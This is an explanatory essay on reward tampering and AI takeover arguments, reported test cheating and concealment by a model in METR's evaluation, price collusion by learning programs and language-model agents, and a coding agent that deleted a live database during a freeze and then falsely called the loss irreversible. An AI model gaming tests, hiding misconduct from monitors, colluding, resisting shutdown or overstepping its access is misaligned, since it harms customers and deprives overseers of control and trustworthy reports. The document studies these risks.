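Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on a few quantities. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent's ordinary work keeps it there. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$, and the experiment interrupts its work at a loss of $c$ in reward. If the camera hypothesis turns out to be right, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain 0.4 on each of the $N$ days it still counts. The experiment pays if

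$$p \times 0.4 \times N > c$$

If $p$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.5, the experiment is worthwhile only if the agent plans more than 125 days ahead. If it plans only five days ahead, $p$ has to exceed 25%. If $p$ is one in a billion, the agent has to plan more than three million years ahead, so in practice it would never run the experiment.

If the agent runs the experiment, the paper shows 1, the box still shows 0.6, and the agent receives a reward of 1. This contradicts the box hypothesis, so the agent drops it. The result was certain because the engineers had connected the reward to the camera. Cohen says that the two hypotheses are equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the channel, and that they predict different rewards only once the agent interferes.

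### Why the paper is not the end of it

Staring at a piece of paper is useless but harmless. The danger is that the agent has an incentive to keep the paper there. People who noticed would switch the agent off, and an agent that maximizes long-term reward has an incentive to prevent this because it would lose all its future reward.

Cohen's example is an agent that can raise the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. In expectation, this adds $9 \times 10^{-7}$ of a million years, or about 0.9 years, of maximal reward. The reward doesn't penalize energy use, so the agent would use the energy this takes, then look for a way to reduce the remaining risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would end up competing with humanity for every joule of usable energy, including the energy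 people need to grow food.

The interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily edit its own memory so that the stored reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would still need to secure the computer against them.

### Six assumptions

In the interview Cohen lists what the conclusion depends on:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
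2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin by treating the camera hypothesis as vastly less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. Experimenting on its own reward is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of the reward.
6. If a contest with people over that control can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent wins it.

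To support the claim about hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, for 50 rounds each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds to work out what earns points. A program with one narrow job never has to do this, so the argument concerns agents that learn new tasks as they go.

The assumption about plausibility fails for chess programs. "I get reward when I win" is a short description of a chess program's experience. The rival description must include a planet, a computer on it and a way to corrupt that computer, so a learner that prefers simple explanations gives it very little weight. In AIXI, each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves the hypothesis's weight, so 30 extra bits make it about a billion times less plausible. But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, so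 the camera hypothesis adds little to the program's length. It could add 5 bits or 50, depending on the design, and nobody has measured this for a real system.

Developers might try to widen the gap by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen answers that the agent can adjust the camera hypothesis to "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which again fits all the data. But the adjusted hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such steps could make the agent disregard it.

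Experiments may also put more reward at risk than they seem to. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that people notice the paper and switch the agent off for good. A longer horizon then does little to favor the experiment, because the agent has more to lose as well as more to gain. With the numbers above and $p$ at 1%, the experiment is worthwhile for the agent only if $s$ is below about 0.7%, however long the horizon. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find an experiment that sacrifices little reward, but it would also have to be one that people are unlikely to notice.

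The claim that an agent could take over the world is the largest step in the argument and has the least support. The interviewer pointed out that large, well-organized groups of people have tried and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. He also doubts that a moderately advanced agent would cause a smaller version of the disaster, because people would shut it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. This makes the argument difficult to test, since an agent too weak to overpower people should not tamper with its reward. Good behavior by today's systems is therefore only weak evidence that stronger ones would behave well.

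Cohen thinks that using other AI systems to watch the strongest one fails if the overseers are also reward maximizers, because the strongest agent can offer them maximal reward forever in return for doing nothing. They would not need to negotiate or conspire. He doesn't have this worry about overseers that imitate people. In a conversation with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024, he compared a chain of such imitators to an ordinary human organization.

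### Designs that break an assumption

The argument needs all six assumptions, so a designer can try to make one of them false. The simplest way is to shorten the agent's horizon, so that experimenting would sacrifice a larger share of the total reward it considers. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward. He warns, however, that it might break the clock that marks the end of the hour, so the horizon has to be shorter than the time the agent would need to break the clock.

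Cohen has also proposed putting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator who asks it questions and rewards the answers. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the agent's episode before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its answers could affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward, so it has no incentive to influence what the operator does after leaving. It could still flatter or mislead the operator for a higher reward, which Cohen calls bad but not a disaster. The room also makes the agent slow to use, because one person has to understand its answers before anyone can benefit from them.

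Another of his designs violates the assumption about rational planning. This pessimistic agent considers several models of the world that fit its experience and judges each action by the worst plausible result. Suppose three models predict rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.58 for carrying on as usual, and 1, 0.9 and 0 for covering the camera. Covering the camera has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.59, but the agent compares the worst predictions, 0 and 0.58, and leaves the camera alone. The same caution would also make it pass up many harmless new ideas.

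Another option is to change how the agent evaluates the future. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyzes when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process. A related post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describes a principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization, in which the agent scores every possible future with the reward function it has now. The agent gains nothing by rewriting that function to return 1 forever, because it also uses its current function to score the future in which it does so.

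An agent that judges the future by today's reward function protects the function but not necessarily its inputs. If the function scores whatever number the camera delivers, a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera still scores 1. Such an agent may also resist people's attempts to correct it, as the factory controller would.

### Whether training produces a pursuit of reward

Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, disputes a premise that comes before all six assumptions. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his website TurnTrout, he argues that training a system with reward does not generally produce a system that pursues reward. A later edit limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, which adjust a network's behavior directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network after each action by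 the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the return was high, the action becomes more likely in similar situations. The return appears only in this update, so the network does not need to represent it to act.

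Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that the button changes its network. Turner asks why it would then grab the button, since training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash and no one has rewarded it for thinking about buttons. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer cleans up.

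Textbook theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learner ends up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner argues that these conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The rule above strengthens only actions the network has taken. If a network has a one-in-a-million chance of covering its camera in each episode and training lasts 100,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so, in which case training never strengthens that behavior.

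Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He accepts that AIXI is one, and expects it would seize its reward and kill everybody. But he knows of no real training method that gets closer to AIXI as the method improves.

Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with prompting the essay, remarks in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. The owner would be no better off if the robot seized the button to protect its interest in trash. Turner's objection therefore rules out one motive for tampering, but not the instrumental motive from the factory example.

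### Replies to Turner

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives his main reply without using the word "reward". An agent that moves from one new game to the next has to observe something, such as the score on the screen, that it treats as information about what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, which it can tamper with. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to work for the words "perfect, that's great" could arrange for its microphone to pick them up. Cohen also thinks it implausible that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

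Both men discuss evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Turner takes this as proof that selecting for something need not produce a system that pursues it. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with reward, as in the CoinRun example.

Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer because it can test a change only in someone's actual life. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, detect that the old habits fail there, and correct them in advance. He expects better algorithms to discard policies that merely resemble reward maximization. This is a prediction about future methods, and it applies best to methods that train on simulated situations, which Turner's essay largely doesn't address.

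Gwern takes a position closer to Cohen's. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is. Turner suggests in a footnote that the deciding factor is probably how much of a system's computation is search done while it runs.

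Cohen's reply applies most strongly to systems that keep receiving something like a score while they work. Language-model agents, for instance, see test results, error messages and users' comments. If such an agent has learned to treat passing a test as its goal, it could tamper with the test results, even though nobody is calculating a reward.

Language models have also led Turner to withdraw part of his case. He had argued that, early in training, a system could not yet have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. In a follow-up on TurnTrout, he says he had not understood how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. The text they learn from describes reward and AI systems that pursue it, and they might come to imitate that stereotype. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise from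 standard training alone.

### What trained language models have done

People use "reward hacking" for two behaviors that Turner wants to distinguish. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the test in a way nobody intended, for instance by writing a program that returns the expected answers without calculating them. In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the reward signal as an end in itself, and reward tampering is the clearest example. Turner thinks almost everything researchers have observed so far is specification gaming.

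Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) was an early attempt to produce tampering. According to Turner, the researchers tried to lead Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He takes this as evidence for his view, and a system that strongly wanted reward would surely have tampered more often. But at the same rate, a million runs would include about 240 cases of tampering. The model tested was also much weaker than those of 2026.

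Gaming the test has since become common enough to disrupt measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

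METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
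|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | over 270 | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is for tasks many times longer than any in the test, so it depends heavily on extrapolation. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating discards all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR's standard is to count cheating as failure, which gives a horizon more than 20 times shorter than counting it as success. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

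GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by breaking the rules of a task to pass its test. A system that pursues reward would be expected to do this, but so would one that had merely learned to make tests pass by any available route because that habit earned reward in training. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which fits a habit triggered by particular situations at least as well as a steady pursuit of reward.

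METR also reports that the model concealed misbehavior. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. This is more worrying than a shortcut in a coding test because it undermines monitoring. But concealment does not show what the model's motive was either, since training could teach a model to hide its shortcuts if the shortcuts people noticed received less reward.

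A model's written reasoning is not enough to show whether it is a reward optimizer. Turner lists several possible explanations for a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else. It would count as a reward optimizer only if it valued reward in itself.

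An experiment would settle the question if it offered a system a clear choice between a higher reward with the task undone and a finished task with no extra reward. Turner has committed to accepting that he was wrong if a system chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned to do so from standard training without instructions to maximize reward. METR did not design its evaluation to test this. The cheating therefore supports the learned-habits explanation, and so far no result from GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier Claude experiment shows a general pursuit of reward.

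The difference between a habit and the pursuit of reward matters when an agent gets new kinds of access. A habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, where developers can hope to find and correct it. An agent that pursued reward would try to influence its reward signal wherever it could, including in situations developers had not thought to test.

### Banning what nobody can test

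*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) turned the argument into a legal proposal, under which developers would not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and governments would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were co-authors. According to the Center for AI Policy interview, the paper defines these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it better serves a given goal over a long horizon. Agents trained to maximize long-term reward are the main example, but the definition does not depend on reward, so the proposal could still hold if Turner is right about reward.

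The case for a ban instead of a safety test is that a test would be either dangerous or unreliable. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley institute where Cohen worked, raises the question of how anyone could check whether a system would escape control without giving it a chance to escape. A simulated chance works only until the system recognizes the test, because it then has every reason to behave well until people deploy it. Cohen warns that simulated tests could succeed for years, in hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first system that recognized them.

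METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered cheating, and OpenAI's monitoring caught other misconduct. METR finds the monitoring result reassuring because it suggests that worse tendencies would also have been found. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, which would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. But METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and says it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves better or just avoids detection would take deep access to a company's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

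Regulators would need to recognize a dangerous agent before anyone ran it. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power needed to train a system that has them, though he calls computing power a crude measure. Osogami, in *Position* (2025), objects that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning while they run. He would regulate systems by the length of the action sequences they carry out autonomously. Boddy and Joseph, whose paper is described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), would measure an agent's degree of agency from its internal representations and set limits according to the risk of its use. Their approach would allow more useful agents than a ban, if the measurement can be made reliable.

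Cohen concedes that his rule would stop some harmless systems. He thinks some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build only those. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they become. That exemption is hard to apply to current language models, which he describes as an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning. In 2024 he thought most of their strength came from imitation and that their reinforcement learning was weak. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning to make agents work for days at a time, the exemption would cover less, and companies that sell these agents would lose more money from a ban.

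## Pricing programs rewarded for profit

A fixed reward can lead a program to a harmful strategy even if the program knows nothing about cameras, people or its own reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two simple programs set prices in a simulated market and rewarded each only for its own firm's profit. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. They learned to keep prices high and to respond to price cuts in a way that made cutting unprofitable. Customers paid more, but their losses were not part of either reward.

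### The market

Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make. The two products are similar but not identical, and customers can also buy neither. With 100 potential customers and prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 0.25 determines how readily customers switch to the cheaper one. Three pairs of prices show what is at stake:

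| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. If both firms charge 1.92, one of them can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.0 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the cut leads both firms to charge 1.47 in the next period, the firm that made it loses 11.4, more than the 7.3 it gained. High prices can therefore last as long as a cut reliably brings retaliation. Economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments.

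### How the programs learned

The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its memory held only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 situations. It stored everything it learned in a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The cell $Q(s,a)$ holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the price with the highest estimate from then on.

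After each period, the program updates the cell for the situation it was in and the price it charged. It keeps most of the old estimate and mixes in a new one, which is the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best-looking price in the next situation, $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the profit and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose a cell holds 600, the program earns 34, the best cell in the next situation holds 620, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The new estimate is $34 + 0.95 \times 620 = 623$, so the cell rises to $0.85 \times 600 + 0.15 \times 623 \approx 603$. The rule contains no reference to retaliation and no built-in preference for high prices.

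The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often, because a program that always charged the price that looked best would never test the others. In the main experiment, 67% of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They treated a session as finished once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

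### High prices and retaliation

They measured the result by how far the average profit $\pi$ had risen from the competitive profit $\pi^N$ toward the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

This profit gain averaged 85% in the main experiment. The average varied between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. One common final price was 1.78, which is 21% above the competitive price.

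To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then forced one program, for a single period, to charge the price with the highest immediate profit. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. When the first program regained control, it did not immediately return to 1.78, even though its rival's last price had been high. In most cases prices climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

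When the forced price cut was small, both programs then dropped their prices below the forced level. This makes sense as a punishment, but it would not be expected from a system that was merely drifting back to normal after a disturbance.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

Programs might also charge high prices because they have not learned to compete. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raises prices. The programs restricted it even more when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Calvano and colleagues doubt that this was collusion.

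Calvano and colleagues checked their programs by removing the conditions collusion needs. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to about 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price allowed. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. So the programs learned to compete, roughly, when competing was the only sensible strategy. They also calculated the best possible response to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions both programs were playing it, and the average loss from not playing it was 0.2%.

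This is good evidence of collusion in these programs, but others may behave differently. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later analyzed pricing programs whose behavior reopened the question of collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn to collude. If they are right, whether customers face collusion could depend on a technical setting that a firm chose for other reasons.

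Unlike in the factory example, a short horizon removes most of the harm in this market, because the high prices depend on future retaliation. But shortening the horizon would reduce the firm's profit, so the firm has no commercial reason to do it.

### Learning time and simplified markets

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. No shop would tolerate this, because if the programs changed prices every five minutes, they would take about eight years to settle and would set random prices for much of that time.

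Calvano and colleagues' partial answers are that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But collusion was largely specific to each pair of programs. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still mean months at five minutes per period.

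Trading programs could complete the same number of periods in days or hours. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found that Q-learning programs trading for speculators can also sustain profits above the competitive level. Supply and demand work differently in financial markets, so the pricing results do not carry over directly. But trading volumes are so large that even a small effect on prices could be worth a lot of money.

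The simulated market is also simpler than a real one. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a firm entered and left at random, and the punishments became mild. Calvano and colleagues tested these complications separately, but a real market has many of them at once. They also did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard to tell whether a rival lowered its price to undercut the others or because its supplies got cheaper.

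Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German gas stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu as empirical support for the concern. They also cite a 2026 paper by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain the faster growth, but so could better estimates of what customers will pay, or differences between the firms that buy such software and those that don't.

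### Language models as pricing agents

The objection about learning time largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of prices and its own results, along with notes it had written earlier, and chose a price. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. The models were given the profit goal in words, whereas the Q-learning programs received profit as a number.

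Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two versions of the instructions. One version told the model not to undermine profitability. The other reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. The reminder contained no new information, because models given either version answered correctly when asked whether a lower price increases sales.

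In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, and its profit gain on the measure above was about 43%. That is half the gain the Q-learning programs achieved, but GPT-5.2 took 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

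As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three runs, so it was not simply bad at setting prices. However, the evidence that it punished rivals is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first version of the instructions, when one model cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next period. When a model with these instructions competed with one that had the reminder about undercutting, the model with the reminder earned more. Some of the high prices may therefore have come from a general tendency not to cut prices, which a rival could exploit.

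Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars helped explain this reluctance by going back to earlier points in the sessions and replacing the model's notes. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised its next price modestly, by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

Telling models with the undercutting reminder that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit should weaken collusion, but the average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. Lowering the discount factor in a Q-learning program directly reduces the weight it gives to future profit, while telling a language model to be less patient may not affect its prices.

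Collusion can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the markets between themselves.

### The vending-machine simulations

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives models more freedom. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 outearned its rivals in early 2026, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices.

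In the Arena version, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. A run reported in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

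Newer models have not steadily improved in this respect. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena test against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 colluded less, apparently because it expected to be punished. In an example from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it called raising prices with a competitor "risky and probably against the rules". It sometimes speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain, so it might act differently if it expected none.

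These runs are weaker evidence than the pricing experiments of what a profit objective produces by itself. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" encourages ruthless behavior, and a model that recognizes a simulation may treat it as a game. The runs do show that current models will openly propose a cartel when they can communicate. Open proposals make supervision easier because the emails record the agreement.

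### What a reviewer would see

The Q-learning programs left no such record. A reviewer approving each of their prices could not see the harm in any single price, because it comes from how each program's prices depend on its rival's. A price of 1.78 for something that costs 1 to make looks ordinary. A drop to 1.54 after a rival's cut looks like healthy competition, but it punishes the rival and so keeps the price at 1.78 the rest of the time. Competition policy also misses this harm, because it typically targets explicit agreements.

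Reading a language model's notes would be of limited help in spotting collusion. Of the 88,419 sentences of plans that Fish and colleagues collected from GPT-4, only 239 mentioned a price war. Asking the model is no better. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, its answer was no. A seller acting in good faith could believe that answer and still end up with a program that keeps prices high.

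The forced price cut works better because it tests the strategy directly. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and run such tests in a copy of the market. Authorities would also need the competitors' programs, because the strategy depends on both sides' programs. If the programs use language models, authorities would need the exact instructions too, because adding one sentence can change the result.

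### Recommending prices instead of setting them

A program that only recommended prices to managers would probably not have prevented the collusion. Fish and colleagues told the model that its task was to help a user set a price, and the surrounding software applied its answers. If managers had approved every recommendation, the prices would have been the same. Managers would have had little reason to object, because profits were high and the customers who paid for them would have had no say. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that something similar will happen in finance, where a system becomes the decision-maker in practice as people come to trust and depend on its advice.

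Human involvement could still weaken collusion. If managers took a day to approve each response, a firm would be more tempted to cut its price because it would gain a day of extra sales before rivals could retaliate. Managers who set prices without the program might also collude less. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers but rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later experiments found more collusion. With four sellers, the Q-learning programs achieved more than half of the possible profit gain.

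A program that recommends prices could help more if it displayed its whole strategy, including what it would charge after each possible move by a competitor. For a Q-learning program with one competitor, the strategy is a table of 225 entries, which would show the retaliation. But the manager's firm profits from the retaliation, so someone who represents the customers would have to read the table too.

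## Harm from access alone: Knight Capital and the deleted databases

The pricing programs raised prices because their rewards favored it. A program can also do great harm without maximizing anything, if it has enough access and somebody makes an ordinary mistake. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way on the morning of August 1, 2012. The program responsible was built only to split up customers' orders and send them to exchanges.

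### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took in "parent" orders from customers and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. It also contained a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

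In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages often exposes such mistakes, but it probably could not here because no orders would carry the flag until the program opened.

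On August 1 seven servers handled those orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trading also affected other investors, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

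Knight's staff had time to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

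In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse. Power Peg was still on those servers, and orders that used the flag in its new sense were still arriving, so they now set off Power Peg there as well.

Knight could have cut the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, but its staff had no guidance on when to do that. No one could have approved each order at 1,500 trades a second, but requiring approval of the installation would have worked. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the event.

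An automatic limit would have been even better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on a Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send erroneous orders. Its formal review of its controls mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, so it was unlikely to reveal missing ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under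 its rule on brokers' access to markets.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

Language-model agents bring a different source of error because they choose steps that nobody programmed. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on code changes. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, was trying out the product and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

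The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still write to the live database, so the freeze held only if the model followed it. An approval step would probably have helped in this case. Lemkin was watching closely and had forbidden all changes, so any request to alter the database would have stood out.

Lemkin wrote that the agent told him the deletion was irreversible, and that he then found Replit's rollback function could restore the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so the agent that caused the damage is a bad source on how to repair it.

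The agent also produced false data. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes this as an attempt to cover up errors, but the motive is less well established than the fabrication. A coding agent may also invent records because a program needs something to display. In either case, the owner ends up with a database that mixes real and invented people.

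Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones. He also promised to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The planning mode turns the agent back into a tool, and the separation removes its access to live data. Both improve on the freeze because they still work when the model ignores an instruction.

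### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

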